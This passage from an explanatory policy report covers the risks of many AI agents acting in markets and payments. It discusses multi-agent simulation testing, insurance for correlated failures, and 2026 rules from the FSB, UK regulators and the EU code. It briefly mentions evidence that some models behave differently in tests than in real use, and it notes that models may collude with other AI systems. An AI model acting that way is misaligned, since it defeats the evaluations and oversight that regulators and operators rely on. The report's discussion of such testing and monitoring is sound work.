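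The limit that contains a failure also makes the market less useful, because a household wants its agent to buy real food with real money, and a business may need to pay a supplier far more than $500. Moltbook showed that a site meant for agents is not a controlled environment unless its owner checks who enters.

Separate venues could also divide the market and harm competition. Breeden warned of "walled gardens" if AI firms and payment companies each develop their own rules for how agents deal with one another and with shops. A shop might then have to support several incompatible systems, and a customer's agent might see only the products in one of them. Common technical rules could reduce this problem, but connecting the venues would give errors more ways to spread.

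### Tests with many agents

Before release, developers and regulators can run many agents together in a simulation to look for dangerous interactions. The Financial Stability Board draft recommends that firms test how their agents interact with others before and after deployment. A public body such as a central bank could run these tests on agents from competing firms.

Breeden mentioned several ways for central banks to do this. The Bank of England already has experience of stress simulations in which firms respond over several rounds as they learn what others have done. Central banks could also build a "digital twin" of the financial system, a detailed simulation of its participants and the links between them.

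Bisconti and colleagues propose measures such as how long an error takes to reach half of the agents and what share of them adopt a risky behaviour. Tests like these could reveal a threshold that testing each agent separately would miss, such as the point at which an update becomes dangerous. But a simulation can only include behaviour that its designers thought of.

Breeden referred to evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. This is a good reason to keep monitoring agents after release. A realistic simulation helps with this problem, but it must contain plausible shops, messages and people as well as other agents.

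### Liability and insurance

Legislators could make operators pay for harm their agents cause and require them to carry insurance so that victims receive compensation. Insurers would then have a reason to charge less for agents with spending limits, identifiers and good records. An insurer also sees claims from many operators, so it might notice a common fault before any single operator does.

Insurance works best when losses occur independently. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 agents, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a $100,000 loss in a given year. Expected claims are $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, claims will rarely exceed $13 million. If instead the agents only fail all together, once in a hundred years, expected claims are still $10 million a year, but the insurer owes $1 billion in the year they fail.

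An insurer facing failures that affect many agents at once would need to hold far more capital, raise its prices or exclude such failures from coverage. If it excluded them, victims would go uncompensated unless governments covered part of the losses. Insurance is therefore more promising for isolated mistakes by agents than for multi-agent failures. Insurers also have few past failures to estimate the risk from.

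### Rules in force in October 2026

Trading rules apply to a firm whether it uses an AI agent or a simple formula. Outside finance, general laws on fraud, contracts and consumer protection apply, but most of the measures described above are still proposals.

The Financial Stability Board's (2026) practices are not binding. When it published the draft in June, the Board said that it did not intend to create an international standard and had not written the practices for the latest risks from the most advanced models, though some would help with them. It published the final version on 15 October. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that this version has stronger recommendations on agents, including that firms set clear triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. It also reports that advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees" was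 replaced with a warning that they do not reason like people.

PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the final version also recognises that an agent's abilities can change when it gains new tools or instructions. This is a reason to repeat tests, but the practices remain advice to individual firms and do not give any regulator the power to halt agents across firms.

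Britain's Financial Conduct Authority named payments by AI agents as an open policy question in its formal priorities for the first time in March 2026, according to Payment Expert (2026). The banks NatWest and Lloyds were running pilots with AI agents at the time. By July the Treasury considered rules for how agents make payments a "high" priority, according to the headline of Out-Law News' *‘High’ priority to establish agentic payment protocols, says UK Treasury* (2026).

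The main British payment regulations date from 2017, before today's AI agents. In its July consultation, the UK government asked whether the rules on confirming a customer's identity, consenting to payments and bearing the loss from unauthorised ones need to change. If a customer tells an agent to "refill the fridge" and it buys forty pints of milk, it is unclear whether the customer authorised the purchase. The consultation closed on 6 October, according to the law firm A&O Shearman (2026). Its questions about agents mainly concern the relationship between a customer, an agent and a payment firm. New rules could settle who is liable for a single purchase and still not prevent thousands of agents from buying the same product at the same time.

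The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closer to covering interactions between models. Its list of possible sources of serious risk includes a model's tendency to collude, miscoordinate or conflict with other AI systems. Developers of the most advanced models who sign the code agree to consider such sources when they assess risks. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties are mandatory. The code does not set up a common halt or a register of agents, and it applies to developers of models, not to companies that only run agents on them.
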